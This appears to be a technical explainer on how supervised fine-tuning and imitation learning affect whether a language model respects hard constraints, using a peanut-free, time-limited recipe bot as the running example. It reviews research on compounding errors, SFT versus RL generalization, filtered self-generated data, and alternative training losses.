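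Real demonstrators sometimes break the constraint themselves. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use a result that covers this case. If each whole answer gets a score between 0 and 1, such as a checker's pass or fail, the policy's average score can differ from the demonstrators' by at most the total variation distance. This distance is half the sum, over all possible answers, of the absolute difference between the policy's and the demonstrators' probabilities of giving that answer. If the demonstrators break the constraint in 2% of recipes and the distance is 0.05, the policy breaks it in at most 7%.

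### Do errors grow with the length of the recipe?

During training, the model predicts each token from text that a demonstrator wrote. When it answers a user, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound as a result.

Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would also reach. Its first mistake may put it in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T of them, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. With 200 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 40 wrong tokens on average, compared with 0.2 if the errors didn't compound.

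Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do produce this quadratic growth. They cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, for which their formula would give about 18 wrong tokens with the same figures.

A recipe bot might compound its errors in a similar way. If it accidentally lists peanut butter in a peanut-free recipe, it then has to continue a recipe that no careful demonstrator would have written. It would likely go on to include a step for stirring the peanut butter into the sauce.

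The quadratic figure is too high for a hard constraint, because a recipe that mentions peanut butter five times still counts as one violation. If every demonstration complies, the model can break the constraint only by departing from the demonstrators at least once, which happens with probability at most Tε, or 20% in this example.

In DAgger, the remedy from Ross and colleagues, the learner acts, the expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. For the noodles, a cook would finish recipes the model had started. This is most useful when the cook can recover from the model's mistake. If the recipe has already used up 15 minutes, the cook can finish with raw cucumber instead of a slow sauce. If the ingredient list already includes peanut butter, the mistake is harder to undo, except by telling the reader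 to leave it out.

DAgger still treats every disagreement with the expert alike, so the cook's corrections wouldn't show which mistakes are dangerous. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) say that such interactive methods neither need nor benefit from information about how bad the consequences of each action are, and they develop a version that does use this information.

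Foster and colleagues challenged the view that an imitator's errors must compound. The older analysis behind that view starts from the share of individual steps the imitator gets wrong. But the SFT loss, summed over an answer's tokens, is the negative log-probability of the whole answer, so minimizing it fits the distribution of whole answers directly.

Their argument is simplest when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. They consider the probability that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the answer. This probability is the same whether one follows the expert's text or the imitator's, because the two are identical up to the first departure. The analysis can therefore switch from one text to the other without the extra factor of T. With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's average score falls short of the expert's by at most

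8R log(2M/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R the range of scores for a whole answer (1 for a pass or fail) and M the number of policies that the model can represent. The length of the answer doesn't appear in the formula.

Human cooks vary, and for variable experts the guaranteed gap generally shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. But the slow term in Foster and colleagues' formula also depends on how much the expert's scores vary. If every demonstration passes the check, the scores don't vary, and roughly the faster rate applies however much the wording differs. So a developer who removes the few bad recipes from a large set also gets a better guarantee per remaining recipe.

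However, the guarantee is too weak to set a sample size for a real model. The students trained about 1.2 million parameters. If each is a 16-bit number, the model has so many possible settings that guaranteeing a violation rate within one percentage point of a consistent expert's would require more than 10 billion recipes. This estimate is crude because many settings give nearly the same policy, but even a much lower estimate would far exceed the students' 200 recipes.

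The argument also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert, and that the model uses the same parameters at every position, as modern language models do. Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the same architecture as the expert in two of their experiments, the walking figure and an Atari game, and varied the length of the task from 50 to 500 steps. The imitator's shortfall barely depended on length, and in the game it shrank somewhat as the task got longer.

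A small model may not be able to reproduce the human cooks it imitates, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can then grow with length again. Even if the best available policy is very close to the demonstrators, next-token training can choose one whose squared distance from them is larger by a factor proportional to the number of tokens. In the worst case, no method that adds up separate losses for each token can avoid this, even if it gives some tokens more weight. The proof uses an artificial case in which each position has its own parameters and the best policy is almost perfect, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it would affect a recipe bot.

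They also mention that a mismatch can arise when the demonstrator knows something the learner doesn't. For example, a cook who writes "add the soy sauce" in a gluten-free recipe may be thinking of a wheat-free bottle. The model is trained only on the words, so it may learn that ordinary soy sauce is acceptable in gluten-free recipes.

### Why a time limit is harder than a banned word

The bounds above apply equally to the peanut constraint and the 20-minute limit, because each check passes or fails the whole recipe. But the model has to learn something different to meet each constraint.

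No demonstrated answer to a peanut-free request contains the word "peanut", if the demonstrators avoid it altogether. A model could learn to avoid it just from how often words occur in answers to such requests, without keeping track of the rest of the recipe. (It would still have to learn about satay and groundnut oil.)

For the time limit, suppose every demonstrated recipe has two consecutive steps. Half the cooks write 5 minutes and then 15, and the other half write 15 and then 5, so every dish takes 20 minutes. A model that learns how often each number occurs in each step, but ignores the first number when it writes the second, gives 15 a probability of one half both times. A quarter of its recipes therefore take 30 minutes, which is too long, even though a cook might have written either step on its own.

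The SFT loss does penalize this. When the first step lasts 15 minutes, the cooks always write 5 for the second, but the model gives 5 a probability of only one half, which adds 0.69 nats to the loss. The model can reduce this loss only by using the first number to predict the second. In a real recipe, it would have to keep a running total, allow for steps that overlap and estimate how long "cook until soft" takes. It would also have to account for cooking times while writing the ingredient list, since including dried chickpeas can make the time limit impossible to meet.

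Foster and colleagues also tested small language models on completing strings of round, square and curly brackets, closing each in the right order. As with the time limit, whether the next symbol is right depends on everything before it. They trained one model as the expert and another with the same architecture to imitate it, then counted how often each produced a valid string. With the same number of demonstrations, the imitator fell further behind the expert as the required completion got longer.

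They attribute this to the task becoming more complex. A rough measure of the expert's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose with length. This fits their theory, in which longer tasks can need more data if they are harder to represent, but the measure is indirect evidence. If recipes follow the same pattern as brackets, a bot might learn to keep a three-step stir-fry under 20 minutes and still fail with a ten-step curry.

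### Can an imitator do better than its demonstrators?

A common objection to imitation is that the model can't surpass the people it copies. For a hard constraint, such as cooking without peanuts, this matters only if the demonstrators break it, since full compliance can't be improved on. It could matter more for a soft constraint, such as low cost.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves a version of the objection. If several experts each answer a random share of the requests, the policy with the lowest loss is the average of their distributions. Its average score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's. Suppose three cooks answer equal numbers of requests for peanut-free recipes, and include peanuts in 0%, 2% and 10% of their recipes. A perfect imitator would include peanuts in 4% of its recipes, which is worse than two of the three cooks.

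This holds if the bot picks each token with the probability that the model gives it. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which exaggerates the differences between probabilities. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives 0.9 to "sesame" and 0.1 to "peanut", a temperature of 0.5 reduces the chance of "peanut" from 10% to about 1.2%. At temperatures close to zero, the bot almost always picks the most probable token, which acts like a majority vote among the demonstrators.

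Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the moves in games between people rated below a certain level. The models never saw the board or the players' ratings. Two models, one trained on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass those players. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data, because a majority vote removes errors only when different players make different ones.

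The proof also assumes that each expert answers a random selection of requests. Suppose one cook makes mistakes only with peanut-free recipes and another only with gluten-free ones. If each cook answers only the requests they are good at, a model that perfectly copies their answers makes neither kind of mistake, although each cook would make some mistakes if given both kinds of request.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass the sources of its data: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. In experiments with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the data helped. For a recipe bot, generalization might be the most valuable, if the bot could learn about allergens from one cook and quick dinners from another and combine them in a dish that neither had demonstrated.

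Before training, a developer can also remove the recipes that fail a check. A model that perfectly imitated the remaining recipes would match their violation rate, which is lower than that of the cooks' full set.

Lowering the temperature doesn't always help. Model A, which gives "sesame" and "peanut" 0.50 each, has a 50% chance of writing "peanut" at any temperature above zero. A lower temperature can also make an error more frequent if most of the cooks make it. Suppose 60% of them forget that ordinary soy sauce contains wheat and use it in a gluten-free stir-fry, and a model matches that rate at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, it would use the soy sauce 69% of the time, and near zero, almost every time.

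## Choosing demonstrations that show the constraint

Since no real model copies its demonstrators perfectly, the developer's choice of demonstrations matters, especially for requests that none of them covers.

Suppose the training data pairs a request for quick noodles with a recipe that uses sesame sauce and no peanuts. The cook may have an allergic child, dislike peanuts or have run out of them. All three explanations fit the recipe, but they lead to different choices on another day. A cook who dislikes peanuts might still fry in peanut oil, which has little flavour. A cook who has run out will use peanut butter again after shopping. Only the parent of an allergic child would always wash last night's peanut sauce off the wok before cooking.

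Many peanut-free recipes provide little evidence that the cook was avoiding peanuts. Suppose that cooks who are free to use peanuts put them in 90% of satay noodles, 20% of stir-fried noodles and 0.1% of tomato pastas. A satay is then ten times as likely to be peanut-free if the cook is avoiding peanuts. A stir-fry is only 1.25 times as likely, so it takes about ten peanut-free stir-fries to provide as much evidence as one peanut-free satay. A peanut-free tomato pasta provides almost no evidence. A developer could therefore collect thousands of peanut-free recipes that barely show the constraint.

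### Inferring a constraint from behaviour

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem, called inverse constraint learning, in which a program infers from an expert's behavior which rule the expert is obeying. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) explains it with an agent that has to cross a grid by the shortest path. The program first plans a path with no constraints, which goes straight to the goal. The expert took a detour, so the program marks as forbidden the part of its own path that the expert avoided. It then plans a new path and repeats the comparison until its path matches the expert's.

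A version for recipes might start with the best noodle recipe it could find, which uses peanut butter. The expert never uses peanut butter, so the program bans it. The next recipe has chopped peanuts on top, and the program bans those too. After a few rounds, its recipes would resemble the expert's.

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) follows the same pattern. In each round, its algorithm trains a new policy by RL under the current constraint, then adjusts the constraint by comparing the expert's behaviour with that of all the policies trained so far. It stops when the latest policy is close enough to the expert. "Soft" has a narrower meaning here than in the parent's request. Liu and colleagues define a soft constraint as a limit on the average penalty over many attempts, so a few attempts can exceed the limit if others stay well below it. This would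 not suit a peanut ban, which has to hold every time.

This method depends on knowing what the expert would have done without the constraint. Liu and colleagues point out that several combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. A cook who loves peanuts but can't use them writes the same recipes as one who could use them but never wants to. Researchers usually get around this by assuming they know the goal, such as taking the shortest path, and inferring only the constraint. No one has a comparable formula for what makes a good noodle recipe. If the program were built on the wrong assumption that the expert liked chilli, it would infer from recipes without chilli that chilli was forbidden.

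Watching the same expert do different tasks removes some of the ambiguity about which constraint the expert is following. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) looks for a constraint shared across tasks, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) fits one constraint to several tasks with different goals. If a family's noodles, curries and biscuits all lack peanuts for a year, the family probably hasn't just run out of them, but it could have either an allergy or a strong dislike. The 2018 paper also analyses which parts of a constraint the demonstrations can reveal. If no dish in the data would normally contain groundnut oil, no program can learn from the data that the family avoids it.

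The choice of task therefore matters as much as the number of demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) lets the program choose the start and goal of each new demonstration to learn the most about the constraint. In the noodle example, the program would ask the cook for a satay instead of another tomato pasta.

### Pairs that differ only in the constraint

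A recipe developer can find out more easily what the cook would have done without the constraint, because the developer can ask. The same cook can write a satay noodle recipe twice, once for anybody and once for a child with a peanut allergy. Any difference between the recipes is probably due to the allergy. The request also names the constraint, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the cook's behaviour, but it does have to learn that those words matter.

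The SFT loss may barely penalize a model for ignoring a constraint in the request. Suppose that every ordinary satay recipe in the data uses peanut butter and every peanut-free one uses sunflower seed butter. A model that ignores the words "no peanuts" can at best assign each ingredient a probability equal to its overall frequency in the data. If every request includes those words, ignoring them adds nothing to the loss, because the answer is always sunflower seed butter. If 1% of requests include them, the extra loss averages only 0.056 nats per recipe. In a set of pairs, where half the requests include them, the extra loss is 0.69 nats, about 12 times as much.

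One kind of pair isn't enough, because the model could learn to leave out peanuts whenever it reads the word "no". The developer can prevent this by changing other parts of the request:

| Request | Demonstrated answer | Habit that it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Satay noodles | Peanut butter and soy sauce | Never using peanuts |
| Satay noodles, no peanuts | Sunflower seed butter and soy sauce | Ignoring the constraint |
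| Satay noodles, no soy | Peanut butter and coconut aminos | Leaving out peanuts whenever something is banned |
| Tomato noodles, no peanuts | The usual recipe | Changing a dish that already complies |
| Satay noodles, no crunchy bits | Smooth peanut butter | Removing peanuts when the user objects only to the texture |

Researchers disagree about how SFT generalizes, so it is unclear whether a model trained on such a table would handle a ban it had never seen, such as "no sesame".

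### The case that imitation memorizes

The best-known evidence against SFT comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision on two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the test prompt stated the new values. In the navigation task, the model had to follow directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and "east", but the test required relative ones such as "left" and "slightly right".

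The researchers first used SFT to teach the model the right answer format. They then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using about the same amount of computation for each. Training used only the original rule. The table shows each copy's results under the new rule, measured as the share of games won or, for navigation, the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task under the new rule | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
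|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In every case, more SFT made the model worse at following the new rule. The recipe bot might fail in the same way if every training request banned peanuts. When asked for noodles without sesame, it might leave out the peanuts and add sesame oil.

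RL improved every score, but only slightly in the card game, where its advantage depended on practice at correcting mistakes. During RL, a program flagged wrong sums and let the model try again. RL raised the score under the new rule by about 6 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round. The SFT demonstrations in the main experiments contained correct answers and no corrections.

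Chu and colleagues anticipated the objection that their demonstrations were too uniform, so they ran another SFT experiment on the card game with examples that included mistakes and the checking program's replies. The model still got worse under the new rule, and they concluded that SFT itself, not the data, causes the memorization. But these examples varied the attempts at solving the game, and they don't mention changing the rule. If a king counts as 10 in every example, the model can learn to reproduce the examples without using the sentence that gives the king's value.

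RL wasn't sufficient on its own either. Without SFT, the base model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't score, and every RL run failed. RL also failed when the model had already gone through too much SFT, and the model kept applying the old rule.

### Varying the instructions

Lin and colleagues tested whether the fixed instructions caused the failure. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on puzzles with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told the models to use other symbols for the same moves, such as the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles with the original commands but none with any of the three new sets.

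A model might fail this test because it can't solve puzzles under unfamiliar instructions, or because it solves them but writes the old commands. To find out which, the researchers built what they call fake environments, where the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old commands. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, so they were solving the puzzles and ignoring the new instruction. Early in training, both models had mostly used the symbols that the prompt asked for, so SFT seems to have taught them to ignore that part of the prompt.

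In the card game, Llama did the same, scoring 68% in the fake environment, but Qwen scored only 1% there. Qwen also won about a quarter of the games when the face cards counted as 5 or 7, so it was at least partly following the new rule.

The researchers' remedy was to change the instruction in every example. For Sokoban, they replaced the four commands with random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. No word had a fixed meaning across the examples, so the model had to read the prompt to answer correctly. For the card game, they used several sets of values for the face cards.

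They also tried demonstrations with worked reasoning, in which the answer follows a written account of the steps that lead to it. The results for Qwen, as percentages of tasks solved, were:

| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Sokoban, new commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, face cards worth 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 23 | 6 |
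| SFT, varied instructions | 91 | 84–92 | 9 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 22–80 | 28 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 97–100 | 40 | 93 | 89 |
| RL | 90 | 55–76 | 10 | 80 | 80 |

Varied instructions almost eliminated the failure on new commands. Llama, which had also scored zero, reached 85% to 91%. The loss function hadn't changed, so next-token training does not inevitably cause the failure.

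Varied instructions barely helped on the test that Chu and colleagues had used, with face cards worth 11 to 13. In Lin and colleagues' own table, Qwen only went from 6% to 7%, although they say that variety resolves the failures in that earlier study. This is probably because the model has to read the new card values and also do arithmetic with numbers that weren't in its training data. Models trained on answers alone almost always failed with larger numbers, even when the rule was familiar, but training on worked reasoning fixed this.

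A recipe bot faces both kinds of difficulty. If it was trained on requests for "no peanuts", a request for "no sesame" is mostly a new instruction. A 20-minute limit on a ten-step curry is a harder problem, like the larger Sokoban grid, and varied wording alone probably won't help. The model may need demonstrations with each step's start and end times written out.

The RL results are weaker evidence because the RL training went badly. Llama solved only 43% of the original puzzles after it, so outperforming that model proves little. For every method, the researchers also reported results from the saved version of the model that had the best average score on these same tests, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

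### How many answers, and whose

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also object that the usual comparison doesn't give the two methods the same amount of data, because RL generates many answers to each prompt while SFT often gets just one.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside maths, covering subjects such as science, planning and everyday physics. Its average score rose from 33.8 to 43.8 after RL with GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt. For SFT, they collected answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, and from the model they had just trained with RL.

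With one correct answer per problem, SFT matched RL on maths but fell behind on the other benchmarks. The researchers then increased the number of answers. RL had produced eight for each problem, of which about 39,600 were correct in total. Training on that many correct answers brought SFT close to RL. Adding about 98,600 wrong ones, for a total of roughly 138,000, closed the gap if the answers came from the RL-trained model:

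| Source of the answers | One correct answer per problem | About 138,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

Hou and colleagues suggest that the stronger model was the worse teacher because answers are easier to learn from when they come from a model close to the one in training. The RL-trained model and the model that imitated it both started as Qwen2.5-7B, so the RL-trained model's answers were already fairly probable under the model that imitated them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes several methods based on the same idea. Some replace expert demonstrations with the model's own correct answers, and others choose the teacher's answers that are most probable under the student model.

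Adding a few answers from the stronger model still helped. The best mixture took 70% of its answers from the RL-trained model in the small set and 90% in the large one. With another base model, Qwen3-8B, an even split worked best, so no single ratio was best in every case. The large mixture scored 0.6 points more than RL, but that lead is too small to trust because each score has a standard error of about 0.4. Those errors cover only the choice of test questions and leave out variation between training runs, since the researchers trained each model once.

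Longer training does not explain why more answers helped. A model trained on the correct answers repeated three times, which took about as much computation as the full set, did worse than one trained on the full set of 138,000 different answers. The researchers suggest that a larger set covers more of the rare ways to solve a problem. To test this, they trained a model on a set without the rarer methods. It used those methods correctly 40 times on one benchmark, compared with 108 times for a model trained on the full range.

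A recipe bot could benefit in a similar way from training on several answers to each request. One cook replaces the peanut butter with sunflower seed butter, another uses tahini, and a third drops the satay and makes a ginger sauce. A model trained on all three has alternatives to tahini to suggest when the next user can't eat sesame.

Two closely related multiple-choice tests account for about three quarters of the gap in benchmark average between RL and SFT, where the SFT model was trained on one answer per problem from the RL-trained model. On one of these tests, which offers up to ten options, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%, far below what guessing would give. It presumably answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Some of what the study calls general reasoning may therefore be the ability to answer in the expected format.

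The wrong answers are a poor guide to choosing allergy data. Hou and colleagues think they helped because a failed solution can still contain correct steps. But 71% of the answers in the full set were wrong, and a model that copied them perfectly would be wrong just as often on the training problems. A supposedly peanut-free recipe that includes peanuts may still explain correctly how to boil noodles, but a model trained on it would also learn to include the peanuts.

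### Where the demonstrations got their goal

Neither study shows that imitating ordinary people's answers would be enough. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model that had already gone through RL on the same tasks, sampling 16 answers to each question and discarding the wrong ones. Hou and colleagues matched RL by imitating a model that RL had produced. These results show that imitation can carry a goal from one model to another after a reward or a checker has picked out the answers that meet it, but they don't show that a developer could have skipped that selection.

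The Sokoban result with varied instructions depends less on RL because its demonstrations came from a search program that found successful sequences of moves, so no model had to learn by trial and error first. Someone still had to know what counted as solving the puzzle. For recipes, a cook who understands allergies could provide the demonstrations, if the developer could afford enough of the cook's time.

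Unlike recipes, these tasks can be checked exactly, since a sum either equals 24 or doesn't, and a box is either on its target or not. A recipe checker makes mistakes that these checkers don't, because a noodle recipe contains ingredients with misleading names and steps of uncertain length. Lin and colleagues say that more open-ended writing needs separate study.

### Sampling, filtering and retraining

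A developer with a checker can make demonstrations without RL by having the model write its own. Hou and colleagues trace this approach back to STaR, an early method in which a model wrote explanations, kept those that led to correct answers and trained on them. For the noodles, it would work as follows:

1. Write many requests, with different dishes and constraints.
2. Have the model write several recipes for each one.
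3. Run every recipe through the checkers for allergens and time, and discard any that fails a hard constraint.
4. Keep about the same number of recipes for each request.
5. Fine-tune the model on what is left, using the ordinary SFT loss.
6. Repeat with the new model, if tests on separate requests show an improvement.

We can work out what this does in the ideal case. Let a(x) be the share of the model's recipes for request x that pass the checks. A model that perfectly imitated the surviving recipes would have the policy

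π_new(y | x) = π(y | x) / a(x) if y passes, and 0 if it fails.

The filter removes every failing recipe and makes every passing one more probable by the same factor. If 20% of the satay-style noodle recipes pass, each of those becomes five times as probable. Their probabilities relative to each other don't change, so this filter won't make the dishes cheaper or tastier. To improve cost or taste, the developer could keep only the best few of the recipes that pass.

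The fourth step keeps easy requests from dominating the demonstrations. Suppose the model writes 100 recipes for plain noodles, of which 98 pass, and 100 for satay-style noodles, of which 20 pass. If the developer keeps every recipe that passes, the satay-style share falls from half to 17%, even though the model has the most to learn from those recipes.

For some requests, the model may never write a recipe that passes. Hou and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B up to 128 attempts at each maths problem, and it still found no correct answer to about 10% of them. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128, but at a 0.1% success rate the chance is only 12%. In those cases, a cook or a stronger model has to supply the recipe. Yu and colleagues also describe methods in which the model sees a correct answer and uses it to rewrite its failed attempt, which keeps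 the result close to its own style.

Repeating the process helps only as long as the checker can find the remaining mistakes. In the earlier example, 0.55% of the accepted recipes contained peanut, and a perfect imitator would match that rate. If the checker misses a random 5% of violations, a second round would lower the rate to about 0.03%. But if the checker always misses the same ingredient, such as satay sauce, every remaining violation contains it, and the rate stays at 0.55% however often the developer repeats the process.

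False alarms also affect what the model learns. If the checker rejects "peanut-free soy sauce" because it contains the word "peanut", no recipe that passes will use that phrase, and the new model will stop telling parents to look for it on the label.

### Demonstrations for the noodles

Suppose a developer can afford 2,000 demonstrations of peanut-free recipes. The evidence above favours covering fewer dishes with more variation in each over collecting one recipe for each of 2,000 requests. For example, the developer could choose 100 dishes, write five requests for each dish and collect four different recipes for each request.

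Most of the dishes should be ones the constraints would change. Satay, pad thai and dan dan noodles often contain peanuts, so they can show what a cook does when peanuts are banned. A few dishes that already comply, such as tomato noodles, would teach the model when to leave a recipe alone. The five requests for each dish should include one with no constraint, and the others should ban different foods or set different time limits. A chickpea curry for someone with two hours can start with dried chickpeas, while one for someone with 20 minutes needs tinned ones.

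The wording of the requests should vary too. One parent writes "no peanuts", another writes "my son is allergic to groundnuts", and a third mentions the allergy first and asks for noodles three sentences later. When the reason for a constraint changes the answer, the demonstrations should show how. A recipe for an allergic child can include steps for washing the wok and reading the sauce label, which a recipe for someone who merely dislikes peanuts can leave out. If the request doesn't make the reason clear, the best response to demonstrate may be a question to the user.

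Worked reasoning is probably most useful for the time limit. Before each recipe, the demonstration could list the steps with their start and end times, then note any ingredients that might contain a banned food. The bot doesn't have to show this reasoning to the user. It should be short. Yu and colleagues cite work which found that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that harder tasks need longer reasoning. The developer also has to check the reasoning. A gluten-free stir-fry made with wheat-free tamari passes the ingredient check even if the reasoning above it includes the false claim that ordinary soy sauce contains no wheat, and the model would learn that claim along with the recipe.

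The developer can sensibly start by sampling recipes from the model they are going to train and keeping those that pass. Cooks or a stronger model can then write recipes for the requests where none passed. The experiments by Hou and colleagues don't show what proportion should come from each source, so the developer would have to try a few. People who know about allergies should read as many of the accepted recipes as possible, starting with dishes that usually contain peanuts, because mistakes there are more likely and harder to find with a word search.

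Finally, the developer should keep at least one constraint out of the training data. If no demonstration mentions a sesame allergy, requests for sesame-free noodles can test whether the model follows the constraint or repeats a habit. The developer can then count how many answers contain sesame and how many leave out peanuts when the request didn't call for it. The second count serves the same purpose as a fake environment. If both counts are high, the model is still applying an old ban on peanuts, and adding more kinds of constraint to the data will probably help more than adding more recipes.

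## Changing the loss while keeping the demonstrations

A developer with good demonstrations can also weight some words more heavily in the loss. In the earlier comparison, model A had a lower SFT loss than model B, although A writes "peanut" half the time and B only 1% of the time. If the developer multiplies the loss on the word "sesame" by more than about 3.3, B has the lower total loss.

For this to work, someone has to mark the tokens that matter. Researchers have mostly looked for formulas that set the weights automatically, or for losses that compare units larger than a single token.

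### Losses tried on recipes

Focal loss gives more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly. For a demonstrated token with predicted probability p, the loss is −(1 − p)^γ log p, where the developer chooses γ. With γ = 2, a token with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual loss, and one with p = 0.5 keeps 25%. Focal loss alone would favour B over A, by 0.28 to 0.38.

Dice loss is based on the overlap between two sets. The Dice coefficient is twice the number of shared members divided by the sum of the sets' sizes, so two four-item ingredient lists that differ only in the oil score 6/8, or 0.75. The loss is one minus a smooth version of this coefficient, which uses the model's probabilities instead of a yes or no for each token.

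*Losses that Cook* (Ottoborgo, Rege Cambrin and Garza, 2026) adds a "topological" loss for the ingredient list. The loss compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, which tend to be close together for similar tokens. At each position in the ingredient list, the embeddings of the whole vocabulary are averaged, weighted by the model's probabilities, to give one point. These points form one cloud, and the embeddings of the reference recipe's tokens form another. The loss approximates the least movement needed to turn one cloud into the other.

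This penalizes small mistakes less than large ones, which is sensible for most cooking. But "peanut" and "sesame" may well lie close together, since both name oils used in the same dishes. The swap that matters most to the parent could then receive one of the smallest penalties.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 pasta, rice and sandwich recipes from RecipeNLG, plus 235 questions about cooking. Each new loss made up 40% of the total loss, and the plain loss made up the other 60%. The final version split the 40% between the Dice and topological losses. The scores below compare 1,000 generated recipes with the references. Ingredient recall is the share of the reference's ingredients that the model listed, and the other columns give the accuracy of quantities, times and cooking verbs.

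| Training | Ingredient recall | Quantities | Times | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 25.1 | 41.5 | 32.4 |
| Plain loss | 36.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 45.1 |
| With focal loss | 43.1 | 54.9 | 48.5 | 41.1 |
| With Dice loss | 44.9 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 50.6 |
| With topological loss | 48.6 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| With both Dice and topological | 47.1 | 65.1 | 62.0 | 57.6 |

Focal loss had mixed results, perhaps because the plain loss is so much larger that it dominates the mixture. With a 60/40 mixture, A again has the lower total, 13.1 against 14.0. The topological loss did far better and added only four minutes to an hour of training. Its gains were smaller on smaller models. Ingredient recall rose by about 13 points here, but by 5 on a three-billion-parameter model and by 3 on a model half that size.

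Three people with cooking experience, all from the researchers' circle, compared 64 pairs of recipes. They preferred the version with both extra losses in 62% of judgments and the plain version in 11%. Reports of missing ingredients fell from 14 to 3. Reports of unrealistic or unsafe times rose from 3 to 7, which is too few to prove anything. The automatic score for times had gone up by ten points, but it measures agreement with the reference, not whether the times are realistic or safe.

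None of these scores measures whether a recipe meets a user's constraint. Ingredient recall, like ingredient coverage, can fall because a model left out an allergen as asked. Added ingredients don't lower recall, so a model that lists every ingredient in a peanut-free reference and then adds peanut butter still gets a perfect score. A recipe can also match the reference's times exactly but take 40 minutes, which may exceed the user's limit. Ottoborgo and colleagues say that their system may not respect allergies.

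A model trained with a better loss also copies the demonstrations' mistakes more faithfully. For example, one printed cooking question is about scaling a carbonara from two servings to four, and its answer doubles the pasta but leaves the cheese, egg yolks and cured pork unchanged.

In *LLaVA-Chef*, Mohbat and Zaki (2024) multiplied each recipe's loss by a factor based on its BLEU and ROUGE scores. They describe this as a penalty for low scores, but their printed formula gives low-scoring recipes a smaller factor. Either version shares the weakness of BLEU and ROUGE, which count every word the same.

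### Lowering the probability of a named word

A developer who knows which words are dangerous can use that knowledge directly. *Constraint-Aware Training* (2026) splits the plain loss in a way that helps. Let S be the set of tokens allowed at some point in the text, and p(S) their total probability. If the demonstrated token is "sesame", then

−log p(sesame) = −log p(S) − log [p(sesame) / p(S)].

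The term −log p(S) penalizes probability on forbidden tokens, and the rest of the loss penalizes probability on allowed tokens other than the demonstrated one. Suppose only "peanut" is forbidden. Model A's entire loss of 0.69 nats on "sesame" comes from −log p(S). The harmless model, which split its probability between "sesame" and "sunflower", has the same loss, but all of it comes from the other term. A developer can therefore give Model A the higher loss by increasing the weight on −log p(S).

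Unlikelihood training does this when there is one forbidden token. At each position, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, add the following to the plain loss:

−α × the sum of log(1 − p(c)) over the bad tokens c.

With a single bad token, 1 − p(c) equals p(S), so the weight on −log p(S) rises from 1 to 1 + α. B then has a lower loss than A if α is above about 2.3.

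They designed the method for models that repeat themselves. When their ordinary model continued a text by always choosing the most likely token, 43% of its word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They treated words already used as the bad tokens, and they report less repetition with about the same perplexity.

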